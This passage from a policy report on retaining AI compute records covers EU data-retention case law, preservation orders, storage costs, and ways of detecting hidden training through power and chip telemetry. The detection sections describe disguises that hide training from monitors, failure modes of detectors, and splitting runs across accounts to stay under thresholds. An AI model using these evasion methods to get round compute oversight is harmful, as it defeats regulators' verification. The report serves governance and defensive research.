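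The court objected that the directive gave no adequate reason for keeping any particular record for any particular time. It did not hold that two years was too long.

### What later cases changed

The judgment did not single out one decisive failure, so governments could still hope that strict access rules would make up for blanket retention. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court ruled that such rules could not. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) explains that countries may require companies to keep traffic and location data to fight serious crime only if the requirement is targeted, for example at certain people or places.

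*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) required a more important aim for more intrusive retention. States could again order blanket retention of traffic and location data, but only to counter a genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order, and the retention must not become systematic.

The German law in *SpaceNet* (2022) required traffic data to be kept for ten weeks and location data for four, much shorter periods than the old directive's. The court still rejected it because even a few weeks of this data could reveal a lot about a person's private life. A shorter period alone therefore doesn't make blanket retention of revealing records lawful.

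The second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment (2024) concerned a French agency that pursues online copyright infringement. The court allowed blanket retention of IP addresses for fighting ordinary crime if the law guarantees a "genuinely watertight separation" from other data, so that nobody can combine the two into a picture of someone's private life.

| Data | Purpose | Is blanket retention allowed? | Maximum period |
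|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Countering a genuine national security threat | Yes, under a reviewable order | What is strictly necessary, with extensions if the threat continues |
| Traffic and location data | Fighting serious crime | No, only targeted retention | What is strictly necessary, with extensions if justified |
| IP addresses of internet users | Fighting serious crime | Yes | What is strictly necessary |
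| IP addresses, in watertight separation | Fighting ordinary crime | Yes | What is strictly necessary |
| Names and other basic identity data | Fighting ordinary crime | Yes | No specific limit required |

The last row suggests that cloud providers' identity checks would be relatively easy to defend, even for individual customers.

The rules may loosen further. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarizes a September 3 opinion by Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court. He would allow blanket retention of all traffic and location data for a wider range of purposes, provided companies keep the categories of data strictly separate throughout the retention period. He still considered a 2022 Belgian law incompatible with EU law, partly because providers could decide which data they needed and could extend the retention period. His opinion does not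 bind the judges, who were just beginning their deliberations.

### How many months is "strictly necessary"?

The court has never set a specific retention period. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) shows that national periods vary widely. Poland requires 12 months, and France requires one to five years, depending on the data. Italy in effect requires six years for traffic data that might be needed to investigate organized crime or terrorism, which its data protection authority has criticized as disproportionate.

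Police mostly ask for recent data. According to figures from 2011, about 70% of the retained data was three months old or less when police first requested it, and about 90% was six months old or less. These figures partly reflect what was available, since police can't obtain records that companies no longer keep. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that police most often asked for data up to a year old in countries with mandatory retention, but three to six months old in countries without it.

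The pattern probably doesn't hold for compute records. Police often learn of a crime soon after it happens, whereas the six export-control and sanctions violations with known detection lags took a median of more than three years to detect. Even in policing, some authorities want longer retention periods for fraud, cybercrime and child sexual abuse material because they often detect these offenses much later.

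### Where the new EU proposal stands

The Commission began consulting on a replacement for the directive in May 2025. It planned to finish an impact assessment by the end of March 2026 and said a proposal could follow by the end of June. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026) reported in *Towards new EU data retention rules* that the assessment was still unpublished. They thought a proposal was less certain than before because at least one influential member state had reservations.

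Most governments favor retaining data for about a year, and no less than six months. Without waiting for the EU, Germany's government wants to make internet providers store IP addresses for three months. The bill was still before parliament in mid-November, when Piratenpartei Deutschland's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged members of parliament to reject it. The party prefers that companies preserve data only after a specific suspicion arises.

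A new EU law on communications data could cover chip rental. An expert group that the Commission co-chaired recommended including "service providers of any kind that could provide access to electronic evidence". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, warned that such a wide scope could amount to mass surveillance. Microsoft argued for possible exemptions for companies that serve only other businesses, which would leave out many companies that rent out AI chips.

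Even if the law covered cloud companies, it would probably require them to keep users' identities and IP addresses rather than records of how many chips each one used, so a compute regulator would still need its own rule.

### What would a compute record reveal about a person?

The telecom cases interpret privacy rules for communications companies, and a company that rents out chips is usually not one. But the Charter applies to every EU law, so a requirement to keep compute records would also have to be proportionate. How strictly the court would review it depends largely on what the records reveal.

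| Example of a log entry | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A company used 4,096 H100s from March 3 to April 20 | The size and timing of a business project |
| The same entry, with the login name of the engineer who started each job | One person's working hours, holidays and absences |
| The same entry, with the prompts that users sent to the model | Illnesses, legal problems, political views and other private matters |

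The first entry reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life. If a small firm is named after its owner, the entry might still identify a person, but it would show what the business did, not where the owner lived or whom they called.

The second entry is closer to a phone record. A record of one job reveals little, but two years of such records could show when an engineer usually starts work and when they were away for six weeks. Cloud audit logs can also contain the IP address each customer command came from, which may indicate whether someone was at home or in the office.

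A rule that made AI companies keep everyone's prompts for years would go further than the telecom directive did. The court found that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact because it excluded the content of communications, and a rule covering prompts could not be defended on that ground.

Preventing dangerous uses of AI would almost certainly count as a legitimate aim. The hierarchy from 2020 matters more, because many compute rules are administrative. A developer that slightly under-reports its training compute may have broken the law without committing a serious crime. Such a violation would justify keeping chip counts, but probably not a detailed history of every engineer or user.

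The court accepted that a retention rule can be suitable even if some people evade it, as a criminal could by using an anonymous phone. So compute retention rules wouldn't be struck down just because determined developers could evade them by training abroad or using shell companies.

### The GDPR's limit on storage

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets an organization keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. This storage limitation principle has exceptions for public archives, research and statistics. The GDPR covers information about people rather than companies, so a log that names only a large company and its chip-hours mostly falls outside it.

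Suppose a provider records an engineer's login name to investigate security incidents, and decides that it needs the name for a year. After that year, it must delete the name or anonymize the entry unless it has another valid purpose. It can keep the company's name, the number of chips and the hours for ten years, since none of these identifies the engineer.

Replacing the login name with a code is only a partial solution, because the provider still holds personal data as long as it can look up the code. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), EU governments agreed in October 2026 on their position on GDPR changes that would keep the definition of personal data but clarify how coded data is treated. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

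Under the GDPR, a legal requirement to keep records is a lawful reason to keep personal data only if it comes from EU or member state law and is proportionate. A US rule doesn't qualify by itself. If US export controls require a data center in Frankfurt to keep a record for five years, the operator needs a separate justification for keeping any engineers' names in it, such as a legitimate business interest that outweighs the engineers' privacy. Leaving the names out would be easier, provided the US rule doesn't require them.

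### Trade secrets

Companies may object even when the records contain no personal data. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unreleased model's allocation log would usually qualify.

But the EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest. Companies therefore can't refuse to keep or hand over records simply because the records are confidential. They have a better argument for rules on which officials can see the records, whether those officials may share them with other agencies or governments, and who is liable if they leak.

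The records also become less sensitive with age, unless the model stays in-house or the log shows how the company divides its chips between projects. An operator could encrypt the older records and give an independent body one of the keys, so that neither a thief nor a single official could read the whole archive.

The governments' October position would strengthen the protection of business secrets while weakening data protection and opening up personal data for AI training, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

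### Business regulation or surveillance of computing?

Supporters of long retention can point out that many industries already keep records for inspectors. Truck operators in the EU keep records of named drivers' working days for at least a year, and US brokers keep records of their customers' trades for six years. Drivers and brokers have chosen to work in a regulated trade, and renting 5,000 AI chips is also a deliberate choice. The court's objection that the directive covered people with no link to serious crime is therefore much weaker for large clusters. Cluster operators already create most of the usage records for billing.

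Compute records may be useful even if inspectors seldom read them. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 EU countries, which found that crime fell after governments introduced telecom retention, although the effect took at least a year to appear. The study attributes the fall to deterrence rather than to more arrests and prosecutions. Developers might be more careful about a compute limit if they knew the logs would be kept for years. But this is one study of a very different group of people, and there is little other statistical evidence that telecom retention works.

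Opponents can reply that a narrow rule may widen over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the requirement falls threefold each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. A hundred H100s at 50% utilization could do that in less than three months. To keep covering equally capable models, the regulator would have to lower its threshold until the rule covered universities and small companies, and eventually perhaps hobbyists.

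Retained compute logs would cover many people who had done nothing suspicious. A newspaper might use rented chips to analyze leaked documents, or a law firm might train a model on its clients' files. The logs could show when each project began and how large it was. The court noted in 2014 that people may feel under constant surveillance if companies keep their data and officials later use it without telling them. Some customers might avoid lawful work for that reason.

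France has relied on a continuing security threat to keep blanket telecom retention in place. One scholar cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal argues that this turns the national security exception into the rule. A government could justify blanket retention of compute records in the same way, since the threat from advanced AI models is unlikely to have an obvious end date.

The supporters have the better argument about chip counts and hours at large clusters, and the opponents have the better argument about prompts and individual users' histories. The hardest cases are in between, especially small customers whose records matter only if their work is secretly part of a larger project.

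### The design features that decide it

Each of the failures in the 2014 judgment corresponds to a choice in the design of a compute rule.

| Feature | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Clusters and customers above a stated size | Every cloud account |
| Data fields | Company, chip type, number of chips, start and end times | Individual users' names, IP addresses and prompts |
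| Access | Named officials, for checking compute rules | Any agency, for any purpose |
| Period | A set period for each field, with published reasons | One long period for everything, or one the operator can extend |
| Storage | Encryption, supervised storage and verified deletion | Whatever security the operator chooses to pay for |

A size threshold would exclude most customers with little downside, but a developer could stay below it by splitting a run among shell companies. The rule would have to treat commonly owned customers as one, and providers would need to keep basic identity data even for small accounts. The court has been more willing to allow the retention of identity data than of detailed records of people's activity.

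Watertight separation would be harder to apply, because inspectors need to combine data from several accounts to find a training run split across them. Customer codes like those in the US trading database would help, with names available only on request. The court allowed something similar in the French copyright case, where the agency could ask who an IP address belonged to once it suspected that someone had used it to break the law.

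Access rules can also vary with the type of data. The court required prior approval by a judge or independent body in cases about personal data that could reveal details of people's lives. Ordinary inspection powers are probably enough for company-level chip counts, but requests for user names or prompts should require prior approval.

A compute law could base its retention period on objective criteria, which the telecom directive lacked. These could include the length of training runs, the gap between training and release, the time it takes to detect violations, and the five years that the AI Office has to impose a fine. They would support keeping allocation records for at least five years after a run ends, but not keeping prompts that long, because prompts are far more revealing and usually add little to a calculation of training compute.

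## Can records be kept only after something triggers suspicion?

Waiting for suspicion before requiring records to be kept works only in part. Once an authority suspects a violation, it can order an operator to stop deleting certain records, but the order saves only what the operator still has. This works when suspicion arises during a training run or within weeks of its end. When suspicion takes years to arise, the evidence survives only if another rule has already made the operator keep everyone's records that long.

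### How a preservation order works

A preservation order usually has five stages:

1. **Trigger:** an authority finds a reason to suspect a violation, such as a tip.
2. **Notice:** it tells the company which records to keep, for which customers and dates.
3. **Freeze:** the company copies the records or stops deleting them, but doesn't hand them over.
4. **Access:** the authority gets separate permission to read the records, often from a court and on stronger evidence.
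5. **Expiry:** if the permission doesn't arrive in time, the duty to keep the records ends.

Freezing a record intrudes less than reading it, so the law can allow a freeze quickly and on weaker evidence. The AI Office's retention orders and the ban on destroying export records after a US agency requests them follow a similar logic.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a 2001 treaty better known as the Budapest Convention, requires its members to have a power to order that records be preserved. In the US, the Stored Communications Act provides this power (18 USC 2703(f)). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, has applied since August 18, 2026 and lets authorities in one member state send orders directly to providers in another. Germany may soon add a national version under a federal government bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes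 zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026).

| Law | Who can order the freeze | First period | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Whoever national law names | Up to 90 days | Renewable if national law allows |
| US Stored Communications Act | Any government entity, without a judge | 90 days | 90 days |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | A judge or prosecutor | 60 days | 30 days, or longer once the authority has asked for the data |
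| German bill | A prosecutor, or investigators in urgent cases | Up to 3 months | Up to 3 months, by a court |

The long case calculated earlier allowed six months for an inspector to obtain the records, which would use up the whole US period.

These laws would fit compute records imperfectly. The US law covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which seems to include a cloud provider renting out GPUs but not a developer that trains on its own chips. It also covers only records the provider already has, so an inspector watching an unfinished training run would have to keep sending new requests. The EU regulation applies only to criminal proceedings, and under-reporting training compute may not be a crime.

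Preservation can also be much less targeted than it sounds. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, objects that investigators regularly make providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of accounts in case they need them later. When a warrant follows, it often comes much more than 90 days later.

### Germany's dispute over "quick freeze"

Germans have argued for years about whether preservation orders, which they call "quick freeze", can replace blanket retention. The justice ministry proposed the change in 2024. According to the *Infopapier Quick Freeze Verfahren* (2024), a court could have ordered phone and internet records frozen as soon as the police suspected a significant crime, even if they didn't yet have a suspect. The governing coalition collapsed that November, before parliament had passed the plan.

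The current bill, still pending in mid-November, combines the two approaches. It would require three months of IP address storage and let prosecutors freeze other communications records when there are signs of a sufficiently serious crime. The cabinet adopted the bill on April 22, according to *RegE IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), a statement by the digital industry association Bitkom. Teichmann (2026) considers the new freeze order closer to quick freeze than the storage duty is, but not a pure version of it.

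D64 (2026), a digital policy association, wants to drop the storage duty and make preservation orders the main tool. It also favors a "login trap", in which a platform records a suspect's IP address the next time they log in. BDK (2026), a detectives' union, replies that investigations failed because the traces were gone before anyone could act, not because the police lacked suspicion or legal powers.

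The federal police examined about 66,000 tips about child abuse images, and their figures partly support the detectives. In 24% of cases, the IP address was more than eight days old when the tip arrived, so if a provider kept addresses for only eight days, even an instant order would have come too late. Piratenpartei Deutschland uses the same data to argue against three months of storage, because 14 days would have been enough to identify the connection in about 85% of cases and 26 days in about 90%. But the Bundesregierung notes that addresses can be much older when police learn of other crimes.

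At a parliamentary hearing on October 7, experts disagreed sharply about the bill, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026).

The detectives' objection is stronger for compute than for these tips, because suspicion may take years to arise rather than weeks. A login trap would also be less useful. The equivalent would be to start detailed logging of a suspected customer's jobs, which could catch the next forbidden run but would not recover records of earlier ones.

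### Two hours of cockpit audio

A rolling buffer can easily destroy evidence without anyone intending it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and continued to run on the ground. To save the audio, someone had to pull the recorder's circuit breaker. A maintenance team went to do this around the two-hour mark, which was too late, and investigators recovered no audio from the flight.

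The evidence disappeared even though everyone knew at once that something serious had happened and the airline was not trying to hide it. A compute inspector will rarely get such a clear or early signal.

Four months later Congress passed a law requiring cockpit recorders to keep 25 hours of audio, on newly built airliners within one year and on existing ones within six. Europe already required 25 hours on new large aircraft. The longer recording would have given Alaska Airlines until the following evening to pull the breaker.

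But the recorder still overwrites old audio, so somebody has to stop it. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the Alaska Airlines case prompted the US aviation regulator to issue a safety alert in July 2026 about preserving cockpit audio.

When the airbags deploy, a US car's crash recorder automatically locks its data so that it can't be overwritten. A cloud provider's software could do the same with a customer's logs when the customer's usage passes a set level.

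### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT logs

The largest known preservation order in AI came from a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other news publishers brought similar claims. They wanted logs from ChatGPT as evidence that the chatbot reproduced their work, but OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it.

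On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs it would otherwise delete, until further notice. The order covered most consumer accounts and ordinary API use, but OpenAI said it did not affect enterprise customers, education customers, or customers with a zero-retention agreement.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users and could conflict with privacy laws. One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but Wang disagreed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

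On October 9, 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had flagged.

The order therefore applied to new deletions for about four and a half months. It came more than 16 months after the first lawsuit, and because deleted chats were normally kept for only 30 days, it could save few that users had deleted before mid-April 2025.

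The publishers did not automatically get to read everything OpenAI had saved. In a separate dispute, Wang ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

The argument about deletion continues. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The US government backed OpenAI on the copyright question in September (ABC News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

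The order for OpenAI to preserve chats was so broad partly because nobody could tell in advance which chats contained news articles. An order to preserve compute records could be much narrower, since an allocation log already lists each customer's jobs by date. Such an order could cover only one customer's records, if the inspector knows which accounts that customer controls.

### What could trigger an order for compute records?

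Five plausible triggers would arrive at very different times.

- **A usage threshold.** The provider's own billing system could notice that a customer has used a set amount of compute. This trigger comes during the run and needs no suspicion, so it could stop deletion automatically.
- **A capability mismatch.** Outsiders might find that a model performs much better than its declared compute would suggest. They could notice within days of release, or after a few months of testing. With release gaps of one to seven months, that means roughly one to ten months after the run. Better algorithms or training on another model's outputs could also explain the mismatch, so it may justify a freeze before it justifies access.
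- **A serious incident.** This could happen before training ends, if an unfinished model does harm, or at any time while people use the model. For a model released after a month and retired 16 months later, that is up to 17 months after the run.
- **A missing chip.** With yearly inspections, up to 12 months could pass before anyone notices. The old site's inventory and the chip's last log entries would be worth saving, but the records of the run itself may be wherever the chip went.
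- **A credible tip.** An employee might speak up within weeks or after several years. The whistleblower in the Extreme Networks case came forward 49 months after the first violation.

These ranges are estimates, since no compute regulator has yet used such triggers. The amount an order can save is easier to calculate. For a rolling buffer that keeps each record for a fixed number of days:

**days of the run saved = buffer length − days from the end of the run to the freeze**

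The result can't be less than zero or more than the length of the run. The table shows the results for a 90-day run, using one example date for each trigger and counting a month as 30 days. These results are for an operator that acts on the day of the trigger.

| Trigger | Example time after the run | Saved with a 90-day buffer | Saved with a one-year buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage threshold | Last day of the run | All 90 days | All 90 days |
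| Capability mismatch | 2 months | 30 days | All 90 days |
| Serious incident | 6 months | None | All 90 days |
| Missing chip | 10 months | None | 65 days |
| Credible tip | 3 years | None | None |

Once the buffer has started to overwrite the run's records, each day of delay in sending or carrying out the order means losing another day of them. In the capability example, if the buffer held 90 days of records and the authority took a month to draft its order, the order would preserve none of the run's records.

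An order that arrives in time allows a shorter buffer, but often not by much, because the order covers only the time needed to obtain the records. That was one of the 17 months in the short case calculated earlier and six of the 78 months in the long one.

A usage threshold could save much more, because the buffer would only have to last from the start of the run until the run crosses the threshold. A nine-month run would need a buffer of at least nine months.

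### Comparing the three approaches

A regulator could choose blanket retention, preservation orders alone, or a shorter retention period for everyone, combined with preservation orders. The table compares these options using the earlier loss curve with a mean detection lag of three years. In the second row, half of all violations set off an automatic usage trigger, and the operator then keeps those records for ten years. The percentages are illustrative.

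| | Five years for everyone | Orders alone, with 90-day default logs | One-year buffer plus orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence lost, no automatic trigger | 19% | 92% | 72% |
| Evidence lost, automatic trigger covers half | 19% | 48% | 38% |
| Intrusion | All customers, for five years | Mainly customers named in an order | All customers for a year, then only some |
| Main cost | Storage and security | Legal work on each order | Some of both |
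| When the operator can lawfully delete | After five years | Until notice arrives | After one year, if no trigger has occurred |

On these assumptions, a buffer of about three years and three months with automatic triggers would lose no more evidence than five years of blanket retention. If the triggers covered 80% of violations instead of half, an eight-month buffer would do as well, although it would be slightly too short to cover a nine-month run.

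The share that automatic triggers would cover is therefore the most important number, and it is unknown. Honest developers of large models would set off the triggers every time. Someone hiding a run would try to split it among accounts so that no account reached the threshold.

A lower trigger would make it harder to hide a large run by splitting it across accounts. If providers stopped deleting an account's records once it had used 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, a customer would need more than ten accounts to hide a run of 10²⁵. But 1,000 H100s at 50% utilization would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over three weeks, so the rule would also preserve the records of many more lawful customers.

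Preservation orders are the least intrusive option if authorities keep them narrow. The German government argues that its version meets the EU court's requirements because each order responds to a specific event and covers limited data. The OpenAI order and the ACLU's complaint show that a trigger alone doesn't guarantee a narrow order. A compute rule could copy the German bill's requirement that each order specify the data and the period, and give case-specific reasons for preserving the data.

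Orders are also cheap to carry out. Under the German bill, state authorities are expected to issue about 1,134 a year and pay companies an average of €105 for each, or around €120,000 in total. By contrast, the network regulator would need about €4.2 million a year to supervise companies and handle fines under the law as a whole. That figure doesn't include the companies' own storage costs. For compute records, storage costs would be a reason to prefer orders mainly for saved weights and detailed telemetry.

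The most serious weakness of relying on preservation orders alone is that the operator gets a chance to delete the records first. The Budapest Convention and the EU regulation provide for secrecy, so a cloud provider can freeze a customer's records without warning the customer. Secrecy doesn't help when a developer runs its own chips, because the order goes to the suspect.

US law makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even before the investigation begins. But lawful routine deletion gives a company an innocent explanation for missing records. A required one-year buffer would remove that explanation for the last year's records, because any gap in them would be a violation whatever the reason.

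## Should detailed and summary records be kept for different periods?

Summary records should be kept longer than detailed ones. Allocation logs, hashes and readings from a building's power meter take up so little space that an operator can keep them for ten years or more. Copies of model weights and detailed readings from every chip are larger and reveal more, so the operator can delete them sooner. But some tests for hidden training work only on detailed readings, so those tests have to be run before the readings are deleted.

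### Storage for 100,000 chips

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 chips and keeps every record for five years. If each chip takes a weight snapshot every ten days, the rate in Shavit's sample calculation, the operator would store about 18 million snapshots. Each would take up 40 GB, half the memory of an H100. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) puts the early-2026 price of a 28-terabyte hard drive at around €500, or €18 per terabyte.

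| Record | Assumed size | Five-year total | Cost of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of weight snapshots | 32 bytes per chip every ten days | 0.6 GB | €0.01 |
| Allocation log | 10,000 jobs a day, 200 bytes each | 3.7 GB | €0.07 |
| One power meter for a whole building | Twenty 8-byte readings a second | 25 GB | €0.45 |
| Hourly summaries for every chip | Twenty 8-byte figures an hour | 0.7 TB | €13 |
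| Power readings for every chip | Twenty 8-byte readings a second | 2.5 PB | €45,000 |
| Full weight copies | 40 GB per chip every ten days | 730 PB | €13 million |

A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes. The prices are for bare drives only. Backups, servers and electricity could multiply them several times. Even so, the weight copies would cost about €130 per chip and the power readings 45 cents, both a tiny fraction of a chip's price.

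Confidentiality is a better reason than cost to delete power readings, at least for very fast recordings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's structure and weights, and even reconstruct users' text. Twenty readings a second from a building's meter probably reveal much less.

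### What an hourly average loses

A building that runs one large training job might draw 10 megawatts while its chips calculate and 7 while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. If calculating takes 65% of each cycle, the average is 8.95 megawatts. A building that answers chatbot queries could draw the same average without that cycle. If the operator keeps only hourly averages, nobody can use them to tell which building ran the training job.

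If a rhythm has f cycles a second and each stored figure is an average over τ seconds, the share of the rhythm that survives is:

**share surviving = |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|**

Averaging a rhythm of 0.9 cycles a second over half a second leaves 70% of its amplitude. Averaging over a second leaves 11%, and averaging over an hour leaves less than 0.01%.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested how detailed the readings have to be. The researchers simulated a site where one job used 90% of the AI power and smaller training jobs ran in the background. The main job was training in 200 five-minute recordings and inference in another 200. Their software tracked the training rhythm as it sped up and slowed down, and they set its alarm to go off falsely in 1% of the inference recordings.

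| Meter setting | Training detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly 100% |
| 1 reading a second | 33% |
| 1 reading every two seconds | No better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second, so a rule requiring five would leave some margin.

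The researchers also tried eight ways to hide training from the meter. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. A small test model trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. The software caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. An operator that keeps only samples of its readings should therefore keep whole days rather than scattered minutes.

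No one has yet repeated this test with a real building's meter. Some ordinary work, such as processing large batches of queries, can also produce a rhythm like that of training, and batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth it out.

Hourly averages preserve the total energy used, which limits how much computation could have taken place. The limit is loose because the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). They found that, in the worst case, energy totals could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. It fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions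 they considered, which include letting the inspector re-run the declared work.

For illustration, 10,000 H100s could do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If the A100 percentages applied to them, energy totals alone would leave room for 3.0 × 10²⁵ hidden FLOP, three times the EU threshold, while the tighter figure would leave room for 1.5 × 10²⁴. The inspector would need the code and data from the declared work to get the tighter figure years later, so an energy total loses much of its value if the developer deletes that code and data.

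### What sensors on single chips can detect

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Reducing the number of samples 256-fold hardly changed the accuracy, so an operator could store much smaller files.

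The researchers made another 680 recordings of disguised training. The hardest disguise mixed small updates to part of a model into a stream of inference, and the software detected it only 48–88% of the time. The researchers then added a rule that checked for the brief dip in power during each update, which raised detection to at least 98%. An inspector could apply a new rule like this to old recordings, but could not use it if the only record kept was a verdict of "no training found".

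The chip's own counters can also be enough to identify training if nobody has tampered with them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters once a second on nine types of GPU and identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but only 43–87% when it was disguised in the ways hardest to detect. Their software relies partly on how the readings vary and repeat within windows of 5 to 60 seconds, and hourly averages would erase these patterns.

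In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson showed the software only the work an operator had declared (reading prompts, generating answers and idling), rather than examples of training. The software then flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 at about 200,000 samples a second. On the test day the software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

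The method depends on good reference recordings of the declared work. In one variation, the software had learned only from recordings of answer generation, but its alarm threshold was set partly using recordings of idling. It missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have had no warning that it was failing. An operator could also defeat it by secretly training while the inspector made the reference recordings.

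The operator should keep the reference recordings for as long as anyone might rely on the results, so that a later inspector can check them for hidden training. Kimpson's reference covered less than an hour and a half and took up about 2 GB. A reference must also include recordings from several days, because checks against single-session references wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

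At Kimpson's sampling rate, full current recordings from 100,000 chips would take up 6,300 PB over five years and require €113 million of drives. The software uses only 25 figures from each five-second window, and storing just those would take about 0.6 PB and cost €11,000. But an operator that keeps only those figures can't later calculate others that depend on the full recordings.

### Tests to run before deletion

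Before an operator deletes or averages detailed records, someone the inspector trusts should:

- search each day's power readings for a training rhythm
- compare chip-level readings with the work the operator declared
- calculate each job's utilization and total FLOP, and compare them with the developer's figures
- check a random sample of weight copies against their hashes and training transcripts.

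The operator should then save the verdict, the score for every window, the software version and the alarm threshold. It should also keep the original recordings for every alarm, because an alarm doesn't prove that training took place. Kimpson's software was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI.

The operator also shouldn't choose which ordinary records survive. Baker and colleagues suggest a method for AI training data and prompts that would also work for weight copies. The operator gives the inspector the files' hashes, the inspector picks some hashes at random without seeing the files, and the operator keeps the matching files. Keeping 1% of the weight copies would reduce the five-year total from 730 PB to 7.3 PB, at a cost of about €130,000.

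A month-long run on 1,000 chips produces about 3,000 weight copies, of which about 30 would survive. The chance that none would survive is negligible. A ten-day run on 100 chips produces about 100 copies, and the chance that none would survive is 37%.

### How a hash tree works

With a hash tree, an operator can delete most of a large record and still prove that the remaining pieces are original. For a year of power readings, it would work like this:

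1. The operator divides the year into 8,760 hourly files and hashes each one.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash is left, called the root.
3. It gives the root to the inspector.
4. Years later, the operator presents one surviving hourly file with up to 14 other hashes from the tree. The inspector uses them to recalculate the root. If anyone has changed a single reading in the file, the result will not match.

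The 14 hashes take up 448 bytes, and the operator can delete the other 8,759 files without affecting the proof.

A tree also makes it easier to decide how much data to put under each hash. Cankaya and colleagues consider hashing all the traffic that leaves a data center with 100,000 GPUs. In their deliberately pessimistic estimate, hashing every message separately would produce 200 PB of hashes a year. A single hash for each month would take up almost no space, but an inspector would have to reproduce the whole month's traffic to check it. With a tree, the inspector can store one root and still check a small piece of the traffic.

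The root doesn't prove that the readings were true when the operator hashed them, or that the hourly averages were calculated correctly. The inspector can test the averages against the surviving files. If the operator falsified 1% of the averages and kept the files for 300 hours that the inspector had picked at random, the inspector would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false average.

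Short records need extra protection, because someone can guess the contents, hash each guess and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could recover a meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month. A power reading with 65,536 possible values would take far less than a second. The usual solution is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. If the operator later deletes both the number and the record, nobody can recover the record by guessing.

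As with Shavit's snapshots, a hash proves little once the original file is gone, and the operator can blame the loss on a broken drive. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that the operator keeps all the hashed files for as long as the agreement requires.

Repeating the training run usually won't exactly recreate a deleted copy of a model's weights, because of hardware noise. Developers with fully deterministic computing systems may be able to recreate it exactly. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind used such a system to train its first Gemini model.

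The date of a hash can be evidence too. Shavit suggests the chip could log a hash of the training data and settings before a run starts. This would make it much harder for the developer to invent a transcript later to fit the weight snapshots.

### Renewing old signatures

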